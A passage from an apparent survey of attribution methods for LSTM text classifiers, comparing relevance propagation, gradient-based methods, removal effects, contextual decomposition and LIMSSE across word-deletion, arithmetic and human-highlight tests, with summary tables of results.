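| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Relevance propagation, gates get none | 97 | 49 |
| Relevance propagation, gates get half | −3 | 3 |
| Removal effect on the logit | 96 | 50 |
| Removal effect on the probability | 100 | 100 |

Squared gradients do worse than random deletion on misclassified sentences, because their lowest-ranked words are those with no influence, such as "the", instead of those that count against the correct class.

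Relevance propagation scores poorly in the second column, but the removal effect on the logit does no better. Arras and colleagues explain that the logit of one class doesn't show what happens to the other four. Relevance propagation divides that logit among the words, so its score of 49 probably reflects the choice of output more than a fault in how it divides the credit.

The test is biased towards removal effects, because they already measure what happens when a word disappears. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore use removal as the reference point. The bias makes the 97 for relevance propagation more impressive, since this method never runs the network on a shortened text and needs only one forward and one backward pass.

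Poerner and colleagues object that deleting words leaves broken sentences, and that the network may react to these in unusual ways. Arras and colleagues got similar results whether they deleted the words or set their vectors to zero, so the choice between these two methods hardly matters. Both methods still produce unnatural inputs, but removing three words from a text of ten or more is a mild change compared with cutting it down to almost nothing, which caused the problems Feng and colleagues found.

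Small differences in how a method treats gates can also reverse the result, so the method's name is not enough to predict how it will perform. Poerner and colleagues describe a 2017 word-deletion test on a sentiment LSTM in which Ancona and colleagues let relevance flow into the gates. In that test, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT did worse than removal and gradient times input.

### A broader comparison, and contradictory heatmaps

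Atanasova and colleagues compared methods on convolutional networks, LSTMs and BERT, using film reviews, tweets and the sentence pairs of SNLI. To measure faithfulness, they masked words in order of score, 10% at a time until all were masked, and calculated the area under the curve of lost performance. Because networks can stay confident when most of a text is missing, they also tested whether the scores could predict the network's confidence and whether texts that produce similar activations get similar scores. A further test checked whether separately trained copies of a network that have similar activations also get similar scores.

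Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods do best across tasks and architectures. This is compatible with the weak results for gradients on LSTMs elsewhere. Their conclusion summarises several properties, including agreement with people, over three architectures, only one of them recurrent. They also chose methods that work with most kinds of model, such as gradients, perturbation and LIME, and not decompositions designed for the LSTM. Gradients can be the best of these general methods and still do worse than relevance propagation on a recurrent classifier.

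In practice, people notice the problem when two heatmaps of the same prediction contradict each other. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the word "eastwood" has the highest score according to the gradient norm, the lowest according to gradient times input and LIME, and a middling one according to integrated gradients. Someone who suspected that the classifier had linked the name to a label could find support for or against that suspicion. The classifier was BERT, but the subtraction test produces equally sharp contradictions in an LSTM, where relevance propagation puts 99% of the score on the two relevant numbers and removal puts 25% there. Without the known answer, a reader could not tell from the two sets of scores which one to trust as a division of the output.

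### Where the tests agree and conflict

The gradient norm is the weakest of the main methods on LSTMs in every test that includes it. Relevance propagation is at or near the top, provided the gates receive no relevance. The important exception is the moneybag task, the only test that isolates words that act through gates.

The test results conflict mostly for methods whose success depends on the kind of network or question. Gradient times input passes both arithmetic tests but is mediocre on text, where the network is less linear. Removal and contextual decomposition do well in the word-deletion test but fail at subtraction. LIMSSE is excellent at finding the right sentence but poor at finding a distant subject.

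The table below gives the LSTM results. The three middle columns show the percentage of hits, and the last column uses the scale from the word-deletion test on correctly classified sentences. A dash means the test did not include the method.

| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb | Human highlights | Word deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (squared for word deletion) | fails | fails | 25 | 63 | 7 | 35 |
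| Gradient times input | passes | passes | 59 | 73 | 14 | 66 |
| Integrated gradients | – | – | 60 | 78 | 21 | – |
| Removal effect (vector set to zero) | passes | fails | 60 | 86 | 19 | 96 to 100 |
| Cell decomposition | – | – | 77 | 86 | 72 | – |
| Contextual decomposition | passes | fails | – | – | – | 92 |
| Relevance propagation, gates get none | passes | passes | 79 | 86 | 74 | 97 |
| LIMSSE | – | – | 83 | 67 | 76 | – |
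| Random word | – | – | 22 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
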